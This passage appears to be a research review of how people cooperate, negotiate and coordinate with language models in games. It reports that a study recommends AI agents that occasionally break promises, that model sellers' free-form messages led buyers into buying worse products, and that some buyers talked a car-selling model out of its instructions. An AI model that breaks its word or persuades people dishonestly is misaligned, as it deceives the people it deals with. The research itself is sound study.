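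Anwar and Georgalos report that players kept their promises to cooperate if their partner did in 94% to 98% of cases, but carried out only half of their threats to punish a defection. These figures combine messages from people and from GPT-5.2, and the model made most of the promises and threats. In the treatment with a chat every round, people made about 14 threats in total. The figure for threats is based on 108 cases in which the partner had defected, so GPT-5.2 made at least 94 of those threats.

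The result is therefore mainly about the model, which kept its promises but was more lenient than it had said it would be. It gives little support to Anwar and Georgalos's suggestion that people feel bound by promises they make to a machine. People stated only 26 rules in that treatment and followed 22 of them in their next choice, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to settle the matter.

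Talking may help partly by making players more lenient. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested GPT-4 against other models and simple human-like strategies. They found that after another player defected once in a prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game. Anwar and Georgalos report that a 2025 version of this work also found that GPT-4's play did not depend on how likely the game was to continue.

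When GPT-5.2 played without communication, it punished nearly every defection, for an average of 2.4 rounds, and in about 60% of cases it kept defecting until the match ended. When the players could talk every round, punishments lasted 0.85 rounds on average. Talking every round seems to give people a way to restore cooperation after a defection, though it didn't raise overall cooperation above the level reached with a single chat.

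People may also discount a model's words because it produces them so easily. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2023 working paper by Bogliacino and colleagues in which AI-generated promises were more common than human ones, but people believed each one less, and overall trust was about the same. A promise may be more convincing when it is backed by several rounds of consistent play.

### A new partner every round

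In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), Wang, Song and colleagues kept players from building up such a record with one partner. Their 1,152 participants, students in three Chinese cities, played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and knew they would have a new partner in each round. Before choosing, each player sent two messages to their partner. Participants earned money for their points and took home 63 yuan on average.

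The partner was either another person or an agent based on GPT-4. Wang and colleagues gave each agent one of three personas. The cooperative agent aimed to help its human partner, and the selfish agent aimed only to improve its own result. The fair agent gave weight to both its own interest and the common interest, but slightly more to its own.

The agents' instructions differed only in the persona. During the conversation, the agents considered the possible outcomes, decided which pair of choices to aim for, and wrote messages to persuade the partner. They then weighed the payoffs for both sides, reviewed the conversation and past results, and chose in line with their persona. They had no instructions to make or break any particular promise.

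Half the participants knew whether they faced people or "intelligent machines". Among them, cooperation was 0.11 standard deviations lower with the fair agent than with people, a difference that was not significant. It was 0.52 standard deviations lower with the cooperative agent and 0.97 lower with the selfish one. The main results were the same for the other half, who knew only that their partners might be people or machines.

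With 144 people in each group, the data from Wang and colleagues are still compatible with a machine penalty of about a third of a standard deviation for fair agents, so their claim that these agents overcame the penalty is a little too strong. The fair agent clearly did better than the cooperative one, which is the more surprising result.

Of the three personas, the cooperative agent always kept its promises, the selfish agent often broke them, and the fair agent occasionally did. People broke promises to all three agents more often than to other people, but of the three, they broke promises to the fair agent least often. Wang and colleagues had annotators read the agents' reasoning and found that fair agents mostly broke agreements to avoid a risk or an unequal result.

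Wang and colleagues propose a social norm as the explanation. After the game, participants guessed how often others in the same treatment had cooperated and earned a bonus if they were right. Those who had played with fair agents gave the highest guesses, above even those who had played with people. Guesses in the cooperative-agent treatment were split between people who expected others to cooperate in return and people who expected them to take advantage of the agent. A person's guess was also the best predictor of how often they had cooperated.

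On this account, people cooperate with a fair agent because they think that is how one treats such a partner. The fair agent resembles people who are willing to cooperate but stop when others don't. A partner that always cooperates seems less like someone the usual rules apply to.

The evidence for this mechanism is much weaker than the evidence that the fair agent did better. Participants made their guesses after playing, and someone who has just cooperated ten times may assume others did too. Their guesses could be a result of cooperating rather than its cause.

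Wang and colleagues also fitted a curve showing that people cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises. Based on the published coefficients, cooperation peaked when agents broke about 18% of their promises. If the curve is for the odds of cooperating, as is usual in such models, someone who cooperated half the time with an agent that never broke a promise would cooperate about 56% of the time with one that broke 18%. This modest difference may not come from broken promises, because the personas also changed what the agents wrote. To isolate the effect, Wang and colleagues would have to keep the messages the same and vary only how often the agent breaks its promises.

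Participants rated both the fair and the cooperative agents as more trustworthy and likable than people, but they cooperated less with the cooperative agent than with people. An agent's perceived intelligence predicted their cooperation better than its perceived trustworthiness did.

### Why a cooperative model succeeded in one experiment only

GPT-5.2 almost always started by cooperating and drew as much cooperation from its partners as people did. The cooperative GPT-4 agent also cooperated almost every time but drew much less cooperation. Both experiments let people talk, so talk alone can't explain the difference.

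The most likely explanation is that defecting had different consequences in the two experiments. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people usually met the same partner again. That partner, GPT-5.2, said openly that its cooperation was conditional, and it usually punished people who defected. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, nobody met the same partner twice, and the cooperative agent would have kept cooperating whatever people did.

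Experiments among people also suggest that repetition greatly affects cooperation. In the human data in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% of the time when partners changed. This gap is larger than many of the differences researchers have attributed to the partner being a machine.

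But repetition alone wasn't enough to get everyone to cooperate in Anwar and Georgalos's treatment without communication. GPT-5.2 opened cooperatively and punished defection there too, yet the strategy estimates suggest that 40% of people always defected. They would have earned more by cooperating, but they had to learn this by trial and error in matches that lasted only a few rounds. When GPT-5.2 told people its rule beforehand, almost nobody defected throughout.

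Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2025 study by Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov in which communication also increased cooperation with language models in games played only once. Players in these games can't be punished later, so talk must work in some other way, perhaps by creating a sense of obligation or changing what people expect the model to do.

It is similarly unclear why Wang and colleagues' fair agent did better than the cooperative agent. The fair agent couldn't punish anyone either, since it had a new partner each round. Perhaps participants thought that an agent capable of defecting would recognize an insincere promise. The norm that Wang and colleagues propose may also explain the result.

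The choice of model may also have contributed, because GPT-5.2 is much newer than GPT-4 and may write more convincing messages. Wang and colleagues found similar patterns of behaviour when they gave their personas to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but they tested these models only in simulations without people. An experiment could separate the explanations by testing the same model with each set of instructions, and having some participants keep the same partner while others change partners every round.

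### Whether people exploit cooperative models

People take advantage of cooperative machines when they lose nothing by it. In the Trust game run by Karpus and colleagues, Americans whose partner had trusted them shared equally much less often when that partner was an AI than when it was a person. Participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment also took advantage of a cooperative agent, even though they could talk with it. In both cases, people gained by defecting and had no reason to fear a response from that partner.

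The silent matches with GPT-5.2 look like exploitation too. Cooperation broke down in 64% of them, and the person defected first in nearly all of those breakdowns. When the players could talk, cooperation broke down in only 27% to 32% of matches, though the person still usually defected first.

These defections are weaker evidence of a wish to exploit machines. In a match of average length, someone who always defected against a tit-for-tat partner earned 105 points instead of 150, which meant £3.60 less if that match was the one chosen for payment. Many of these people may have misjudged what the model would do. The experiment also had no pairs of silent people for comparison, so it is unclear whether the defectors would have treated a person any better.

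The two experiments that allowed talk suggest different ways to protect a model from exploitation. Wang and colleagues recommend agents that share some human imperfections, including a willingness to break an agreement. Anwar and Georgalos recommend that an agent state a simple rule and follow it. The second approach seems preferable where people will deal with the same model again, because GPT-5.2 won people's cooperation without deceiving them. It may not work between strangers who meet once, because a warning about the next round has no force there. Wang and colleagues' fair agent did well in such one-time meetings.

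## Negotiation between people and language models

People who negotiate with a language model can get much more or much less than another model would in their place. In the largest experiment, with 3,405 human participants, people did either better than every model tested or worse than all of them, depending on the game and their role. That result measures how well people did for themselves, not whether the two sides left each other better off. Some of the studies with human bargainers can't show whether both sides benefited because of how they set up the negotiation.

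### What a negotiation experiment can measure

Suppose a buyer and a seller haggle over one item. Each has a private limit, called a reservation price: *b* is the most the buyer will pay and *s* is the least the seller will accept. If they agree on a price *p*, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines their gains as

buyer's gain = b − p

seller's gain = p − s

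The joint gain is *b* − *s* at any price they agree on, and zero without a deal. If *b* is lower than *s*, no price suits both and they should walk away. Neither side knows at the start whether a deal is possible, because each knows only its own limit.

An experimenter who sets each side's limits can measure the agreement rate, the joint gain and how the two sides split it. The agreement rate means little unless it excludes pairs that had no reason to agree. The payoffs don't show how the person felt treated, so the experimenter has to ask.

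In a hypothetical example, a shop has a language model sell ten bicycles to ten people. The shop would accept 60 for each bicycle, and each buyer would pay up to 100. Everyone buys if the model asks for 80, but four people leave if it holds out for 95.

| Model's price | Deals | Model's gain | People's gain | Joint gain | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 50% |
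| 95 | 6 | 210 | 30 | 240 | 87.5% |

The tougher approach earns the shop 10 more, so it would win any contest that scored models by their own profit. But the buyers lose 170, which leaves the shop and buyers together 160 worse off, because four people who were willing to pay 80 leave without a bicycle.

Fairness scores can mislead when negotiations fail. *GLEE* gives a failed negotiation the highest possible fairness score because neither side gains anything. A model that refused every offer would therefore score as perfectly fair. *GLEE* also has an efficiency score, which is zero when a sale that could have helped both sides falls through, so the two scores need to be interpreted together.

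When a deal has several terms, the sides can also increase their combined gain, for example by trading a quick delivery that the buyer badly wants for a higher price. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, without human participants, and scored each side from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal deal). Telling both models what the other side cared about raised the sum of their scores slightly, from 1.10 to 1.15. When only the seller's model had this information, it used it to please the buyer, and the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither model had it.

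### People and models bargaining separately

In two 2025 studies, people and models faced the same bargaining problem but did not bargain with each other. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people in the United States trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everybody, while each player had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, moving it to the second player creates a joint gain of 70 cents, which they can share using green chips.

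Each player proposed three swaps, and the players couldn't send messages. People received $4 plus whatever they had gained in one of their two games. Qian and colleagues then gave the same starting positions to separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game that used each acceptance or refusal to narrow down how much the other players might value their chips.

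People and GPT-4o obtained between 54% and 69% of the largest possible joint gain, depending on the number of colours. Gemini obtained 42% to 45%, and the Bayesian agents 74% to 80%. People and GPT-4o made similar gains but traded differently. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered, whereas the language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one and sometimes at a loss. The other models readily accepted these offers.

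This makes outcomes in mixed groups hard to predict. Qian and colleagues suggest that people who realise a model concedes easily may start to demand more from it. The joint gain might then stay the same while the model, or whoever it bargains for, gets much less of it. The Bayesian agents may also score lower against people. They earned their high score by making one-sided offers to partners programmed to accept any profitable trade, whereas people often reject profitable offers they consider unfair.

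*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models negotiated the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, so any deal between those limits created a joint gain of $10,000. The human figures came from an earlier study by Heddaya and colleagues. Shah and colleagues ran 100 negotiations for each of four OpenAI models, with the model playing both sides. The table gives the results for negotiations in ordinary language.

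| Players | Median price | Buyer's part of the $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $5,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $6,500 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $8,700 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $10,000 |

Shah and colleagues take this as evidence of fundamental limits in how models negotiate. But when a model plays both sides, a price of $225,000 could mean it is a weak seller, a strong buyer or both. Three of the models often revealed their limit early when selling, against their instructions, which is some evidence that they were weak sellers. A person selling to GPT-4.1-mini could keep their own limit secret, and the model's usual opening offer of $225,000 would then be a low bid.

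The study also varied how much time pressure each side was under and how good its alternatives were, but the models mostly failed to adjust. GPT-4.1-nano, for example, settled at $235,000 both when the buyer had the stronger position and when the seller did. Shah and colleagues have no human results for these scenarios, so their claim that people adapt smoothly to such differences rests on other evidence. All four models were small, so there is also little support for the further claim that better models don't negotiate better.

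### Cicero among people

People were negotiating with a language model before ChatGPT existed. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta presented Cicero, a program that played the board game Diplomacy with people in an online league. In the game, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and try to capture territories called supply centres. They talk before each turn and need allies to make progress, but alliances rarely last because each player wants to win alone. One part of Cicero planned moves, and a language model wrote messages to match the plan.

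Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues asked the other players only afterwards whether they had suspected a computer. Good tactics, good diplomacy or both could explain the score. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*.

The researchers first ran 180 games in which all seven players were copies of Cicero and three could send messages. In some games these three wrote freely, in others they could discuss only moves, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games. The better of the first two conditions gave them 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia gave 2.8 more. Copies of Cicero evidently gained little by talking to each other, but this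 doesn't show that talking to people was useless.

Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited experienced players from Diplomacy forums for 24 games and paid them at least $70 for about three hours. Two to four people played in each game, and Cicero filled the other seats. The players knew that a computer was taking part but not which powers it controlled. They entered their planned moves before talking, so the researchers could see whether a conversation changed those plans. They also marked the lies they told and the messages they suspected were lies.

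Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it had 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had had the same chance. It still finished with more supply centres on average than people did with each of the seven powers.

It was much less successful at persuading people. An attempt counted as successful if the receiver made a suggested move they had not planned to make.

| Sender and receiver | Successful attempts at persuasion | Messages with a broken commitment |
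|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Cicero was about half as persuasive with people as people were with each other. Its messages may have been weaker, but players also became good at recognising it during the game, and they may have discounted advice from a machine or from an opponent who was ahead. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody received the same message under a human name.

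People suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of those from other people, even though Cicero seems to have broken fewer commitments. The difference in broken commitments is uncertain because Wongkamjan and colleagues detected them with software, and only about half of the cases it flagged were real. Still, nothing in the data suggests that Cicero deserved twice the suspicion, so people's impressions of how a model treats them evidently can differ a good deal from its actual behavior.

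People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. Lies made up about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to each other, a ratio of nearly three to one. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 3.7% and 0.6%, a ratio of about six to one, because they divide both numbers of lies by all the messages people sent, most of which went to Cicero. They think players lied to Cicero because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

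The study supports the view that Cicero won mainly through its moves. It offers less guidance on ordinary bargaining, because Diplomacy players mostly gain territory at each other's expense, while a buyer and a seller who both dislike the terms can leave without a deal.

### Bargaining with chat models

Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse (2023), in *Negotiating with LLMs*, invited visitors at a public event in central Europe to buy an imaginary used car from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They collected 41 negotiations, about a quarter of which involved two people bargaining together. Participants knew that they faced ChatGPT and that similar cars sold for between $10,000 and $50,000, and they tried to pay as little as possible. The researchers instructed the model to negotiate hard for the highest price, but also to agree on a fair price. Its opening price was $45,000.

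About 60% of the negotiations ended in a deal. The average price was $21,700, with a standard deviation of $11,300. About a quarter of participants couldn't get below $30,000, while about a tenth paid less than $10,000 and one got the car for nothing. Participants got some of the lowest prices by inventing defects that the model couldn't check, or by talking it out of its instructions. In conversations afterwards with about half the participants, most said the exchange had felt natural, though some thought the model would believe almost anything.

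Many buyers clearly did well, but Schneider and colleagues can't calculate a joint gain because neither side had a reservation price. Some of the possible gain seems to have been lost, because people often gave up when the model refused twice or more to lower its price. One buyer offered about $20,000 and left after the model repeatedly insisted on $40,000. The same model sold the car to other people for less than $20,000, so it could have accepted this buyer's offer.

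Even the number of deals can be hard to establish. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), American online workers had nearly 100 negotiations with each of several dialogue programs. They earned about $2, and doing well improved their chances of winning a $10 prize in a lottery. In nearly 30% of cases, the person and the program entered different final deals. The researchers attributed most of these mismatches to mistakes in recording the deal rather than to real disagreement. Outside an experiment, such a mistake could leave a buyer and a seller in dispute over what they had agreed.

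*GLEE* is much larger than either study. Its 3,405 participants each played one role against a model in one of three kinds of game. In the first, the players divide a sum of money that shrinks with every delay. If it shrinks by 10% each round, $100 is worth $81 by the third round, so an even split gives each player $40.50 instead of $50. In the second, the players negotiate the price of a product. In the third, a seller who knows whether a product is good tries to persuade a buyer who doesn't.

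*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) describes games in which people exchanged free-form offers and arguments with live language models. In Akata and colleagues' repeated games, the 195 human players instead faced strategies that the researchers had worked out beforehand from GPT-4's play.

*GLEE* compared people with 13 models and found that, in each setting, people did either better than all the models or worse than all of them. A single average for "people against models" would hide this, because a good result in one role could cancel out a bad one in another. A model also can't simply replace a person in a simulated negotiation, since the person's result may fall outside the range of the models' results.

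In the more than 80,000 games that *GLEE* ran between models, how well a model did also depended strongly on which model it faced, and no model was best on any measure. Free-form messages made outcomes more efficient and fairer when models divided money, but they did harm in the persuasion game. When a seller could write its own message to a repeat buyer, rather than only recommend the product or not, buyers bought fewer of the good products and more of the bad ones. Both rates worsened by about 13 percentage points when both sides knew the buyer's valuation. Talk helps people and models cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where both gain from a kept promise, but a seller who profits from every sale has less reason to be honest.

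### Whether tactics that work on models work on people

Researchers trying to build better negotiators mostly test them on other models, which doesn't show how a person would react to the same tactics. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025), models bought and sold goods such as cameras and drones under various market conditions, including a monopoly and a seller with a bad reputation. The buyer's score combined the price, how much the seller had lowered it, and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. When the buyer model received this score as feedback on its plans, it made more deals and scored higher.

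People helped set the weights in the score by choosing the better of two written negotiations, but none of them bargained themselves. A reader may admire a tactic in a transcript that would have annoyed them as the seller. Oh and colleagues observe that some models got low prices through moves that "would likely stall if the counterpart were human", and they call for studies of bargaining between people and AI.

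Their follow-up, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a buyer run by GPT-4o-mini that offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and finally got the deal by returning to $480. People usually move towards the other side as they bargain. A human seller who had already heard $480 would have little reason to consider $450, and might take the lower offer as a sign of bad faith. Here the seller was also a model, and lowering the offer still didn't save the buyer any money.

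One of Schneider and colleagues' negotiations comes close to testing the prediction that people would refuse such moves. The model asked for $42,000, and when the buyer said no, it raised its price to $43,500. The buyer replied that this made no sense, and the model took the reply as the end of the negotiation. A single case proves little, especially as the buyer had offered only $20,000 and might never have agreed, but it shows that a person may challenge a move that another model would have let pass.

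People might also take advantage of generous tactics. They would probably accept the lopsided trades that Qian and colleagues' models offered, but they might not offer anything similar in return. The car-selling model in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment had information about what the buyer wanted and conceded on those points without getting enough in return. A human buyer who noticed this could keep asking for more concessions. Schneider and colleagues' participants did much the same when they discovered that complaining about the car lowered the price.

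High opening prices are more likely to work on both people and models. Cosentino and colleagues found that the first price mentioned had much more influence on the final deal than what the two sides valued. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, raising a camera's opening price from $520 to $550 increased the average final price by $5 to $15, depending on which Gemini model was buying. Psychologists have long known that people are also swayed by the first number they hear. But a person can walk away from an opening price that seems absurd. Schneider and colleagues always had the model start at $45,000, so their results can't show whether asking for less would have produced lower prices, more deals or both.

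## Coordination with people, and whether practice with copies prepares a model for it

Practice with copies of itself can make a language model much better at working with people, but its scores with copies don't show how well it will do with people. In one experiment, nearly 90% of a trained model's games with copies ended in an efficient deal, compared with 38% of its games with people. In another, copies of a newer model learned to describe odd shapes to each other almost without error, while pairs of a person and the same model got about three in ten wrong. The players in both experiments shared a goal, so greed and hard bargaining can't explain these failures.

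### How copies settle on private conventions

Suppose two cooks work in a narrow kitchen with a central counter. Each earns 10 points if both walk around it in the same direction, and nothing if they meet head-on.

| | Other goes clockwise | Other goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Goes clockwise** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Goes anticlockwise** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

If the partner goes clockwise with probability *q*, going clockwise earns 10*q* on average and going anticlockwise earns 10(1 − *q*). Clockwise is better when *q* is above one half, so training with copies tends to turn a slight preference for one direction into a fixed choice. The program then earns 10 in every game with a copy. If people are equally likely to go either way and don't adjust, it earns an average of 5 with them.

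A more flexible program could wait to see which way its partner goes. If each player loses a point for the delay, this program earns 9 with anyone who sets off first. But two copies of it would wait for each other and earn 9 at most. A developer who compared the two programs by their scores with copies of themselves would therefore choose the rigid one.

Shared interests also make a partner's mistakes harmful. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In a game of pure conflict, a program that prepares for a perfect opponent gets 3 points if the opponent plays perfectly and 7 if the opponent slips. In a common-interest game, the program chooses an option that gives both players 8 points if the partner plays perfectly, but only 1 if the partner slips.

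Real conventions can be much stranger than a walking direction. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that learned Hanabi together and used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand.

Programs can share a code that people don't understand, even without practising together. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a teammate to certain words on the table. According to *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024), early programs that chose clues from numerical representations of word meanings scored 100% with copies of themselves and less with programs that used different representations. Some programs gave clues that made no sense to people, but other programs of the same type still guessed the right words. Copies of a language model have likewise had the same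 training before their first game.

### Programs trained for a shared kitchen

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues measured the problem in a simplified version of Overcooked, in which two players cook onion soup and both earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. The researchers trained one program by self-play, another within a population of similar programs, and a third with a simple imitation of human players built from recorded games. Then 60 online workers each played in five kitchens with one of the three programs.

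The third program scored significantly higher with people than either of the others. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the others in the remaining two. In a ring-shaped kitchen like the one above, the programs without human data usually kept to one direction and collided with people until the people gave way.

Carroll and colleagues found a smaller advantage with real people than with the second imitation of human play they used as a test partner. They suggest that people learned the programs' habits and worked around them, which the imitation couldn't do. A test partner that never adapts can therefore make a bad program look worse than it would be with people.

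The third program may also have succeeded because the human imitation made more random moves, which exposed the program to more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but later researchers have had some success with varied training. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with a program trained on several deliberately different conventions. It was the only one of four programs to score higher with them than an expert human partner did. The convention that ordinary self-play produced suited only half of the situations in which conventions mattered, much as in the clockwise example.

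Training a program with varied, efficient partners isn't always enough, because people may want something other than the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. All the training partners had learned to make onion soup, so the program spoiled the plans of a person who preferred to make tomato soup.

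*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners, which Carroll and colleagues had suggested might help. Each of 73 participants played with programs trained by six methods, and the method that varied both did better than the other five. None of these programs was a language model, but the results suggest that the choice of training partners matters more than the amount of practice.

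### Reading a partner's hints

People also bring conventions of their own, and a partner that doesn't follow them can mislead people without breaking any rule. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured this in Hanabi, where players learn about their own cards only through hints. For each card played, they calculated the chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. The convention gap is the average of these chances minus the actual failure rate:

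gap = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)/N − (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N)/N

Here *pᵢ* is the literal chance that play *i* fails, and *yᵢ* is 1 if it failed and 0 otherwise. Suppose the hints and visible cards leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, three of which would be playable. The literal chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players fail only 30% of the time when they play such cards, the gap is 32.5 percentage points, and the partner's choice of hint must have conveyed more than its literal content.

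The gap was 26.2 points in games between people and 16.4 points for people playing with one of three rule-based programs from a 2017 study. People took similar risks with all three programs: the cards they played had a literal failure chance of 38% to 41%. But their plays failed 14.4% of the time with the best program and 34.4% with one that chose hints without considering what the person would do next. People seem to have read intentions into that program's hints when there were none.

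Fukushima and colleagues also report a gap of −0.6 points between rule-based programs, but these programs mostly played cards they already knew to be safe, so the result doesn't show that machines can't use conventions. Some learning programs in the same study had gaps of up to 21.7 points. The human figures are also limited, because the games between people came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, and two of the 228 participants in the mixed games supplied more than half of the human plays. When every participant is weighted equally, the gap in mixed games is 14.6 points.

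### Self-play in Deal or No Deal

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) ran an early test of whether self-play prepares a language model to play with people. They used Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items and can score at most 10. After exchanging messages, both privately submit the items they want. If the two requests add up to exactly the items available, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

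If X is the value of one player's items and Y the value of the other's, the first player's reward is

R₁ = X + λY

and the second player's is Y + λX. Suppose a deal gives the players items worth 7 and 6. With λ = 0 they earn 7 and 6, which makes this a mixed-motive game. With λ = 1 both earn 13, so it becomes a common-interest game. With λ = −1 they earn 1 and −1, and the game is one of pure conflict. Researchers can thus change how far the players' interests agree while leaving the rest of the game alone.

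In each round of training, two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games. Liao and colleagues trained the model further on the conversations that earned above-average scores, then repeated the process with the improved version up to ten times. In the main experiment they gave the model no examples of good play, so it learned only from its own better games.

They tested every second version with people. Sixty online workers played 1,175 games and earned 20 cents per point on top of small fixed payments, for an average of $37.50 each. The table gives the model's mean scores. The highest possible averages were about 15 in the common-interest game and 7.5 for a pair of copies in the mixed-motive game.

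| Game | Partner | Before training | Best after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-interest | Copy | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Common-interest | Person | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Mixed-motive | Copy | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Mixed-motive | Person | 0.8 | 4.9 |

Games with copies greatly understated how useful the untrained model was. It reached a deal with a copy in only 6.8% of games, often failing because it invented items or contradicted itself. In the common-interest game, people helped it by suggesting what to request, and their joint score was more than six times as high as when it played with a copy. People had less reason to help in the mixed-motive game, where the model's score with them remained low.

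After training, models playing with copies of themselves erred in the other direction. A deal is Pareto-optimal if neither player could score more without the other scoring less. The table shows the results after ten rounds of training, and the last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Game | Partner | Games with a deal | Pareto-optimal games | Pareto-optimal share of deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
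| Common-interest | Copy | 91.0% | 89.6% | 98% |
| Common-interest | Person | 64.0% | 38.0% | 59% |
| Mixed-motive | Copy | 96.4% | 46.0% | 48% |
| Mixed-motive | Person | 76.5% | 49.0% | 64% |

In the common-interest game, almost all the deals that copies reached with each other were efficient, but about four in ten deals between a person and the model were not. In the mixed-motive game, deals with people were efficient more often than deals between copies. Self-play therefore overstated the model's efficiency with people when the players' interests matched completely, which is where one might have expected self-play results to carry over best.

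The peak score of 11.6 with people must also come from an earlier version than the one in the second table. If only 64% of games end in a deal and the best deals average 15 points, the mean score should be at most about 9.6, unless the deals came mostly in the most valuable games. Liao and colleagues confirm that scores with people in this game began to decline before the tenth round.

Length may have been part of the problem. Conversations between copies grew much longer during training in the common-interest game, where both sides gained by sharing every detail. Long messages don't hinder a copy, but people sometimes didn't read to the end and then submitted a request that didn't fit.

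Most of the improvement came from learning to follow the rules. Errors such as invalid requests fell from 56% of common-interest games to less than 1%. In mixed-motive games with people, the model's scores rose with training (a correlation of 0.29), but the correlation fell to −0.04 when Liao and colleagues left out games that ended without a deal. Between copies, some improvement remained even among games with a deal, but whatever the copies learned about striking better deals with each other didn't help them with people.

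This limits what the study implies for current models. GPT-4 without special training already scored 8.8 and 4.3 with copies of itself, so a model that follows the rules from the start has much less to gain. It would have to learn to make better deals, and that skill didn't transfer in 2024.

Liao and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on just 300 games between people before any self-play. This version scored 4.8 with people in the mixed-motive game, almost as much as the best version trained only by self-play. Two rounds of self-play then raised its score to 5.7, which suggests that self-play works better when it adds to human examples than when it replaces them.

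The purely competitive game gave the worst results, although in theory it suits self-play best. A player facing a negative score does better to refuse the deal and take zero, so two careful players have little to agree on. Copies of the model learned to reach deals with each other anyway, but the model didn't improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests it routinely failed to reach deals with people. The mathematical guarantee for self-play in such games assumes enough training and a capable enough model, and ten rounds with GPT-3.5 evidently didn't meet that condition.

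### Describing shapes and baskets

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested partners that had not trained together. In their game, one player describes an ambiguous figure made of simple shapes and the other picks it from a grid of ten. The players switch roles every turn and learn after each turn whether the choice was right. Each figure comes up five times. In the first experiment, 109 students played with each other or with GPT-5, without being told which. The table gives the results for the first and last ten turns.

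| Pair | Accuracy at first | Accuracy at the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

The copies didn't understand each other well at first, but they learned to and ended up more accurate than people. They used long geometric descriptions, while people mostly used comparisons, such as calling a figure an ice skater, and soon cut them to a few words. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, its new description was no more similar to earlier ones that had worked than to ones that had failed.

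Jones and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to use short comparisons and refined the instructions in games between copies. The copies became as brief as people while remaining very accurate. But the improvement between copies again carried over only weakly to games with people. In a second experiment with 142 people, the instructions raised the accuracy of mixed pairs only slightly, leaving it well below that of human pairs.

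A machine penalty is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, which remained under the new instructions even though 59% of GPT-5's partners believed it was human. Jones and colleagues think partners must interpret images in similar ways before they can build a shared vocabulary, and that copies do this but mixed pairs don't. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

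Copies don't always succeed, however. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), one player described 12 similar baskets and the other put them in order, with free conversation and the same roles for four rounds. The study used GPT-5.2 and 103 people in all four combinations of roles. Accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points per round:

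| Describes | Arranges | Pairs | Change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | +4.0 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | −15.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | −5.3 |

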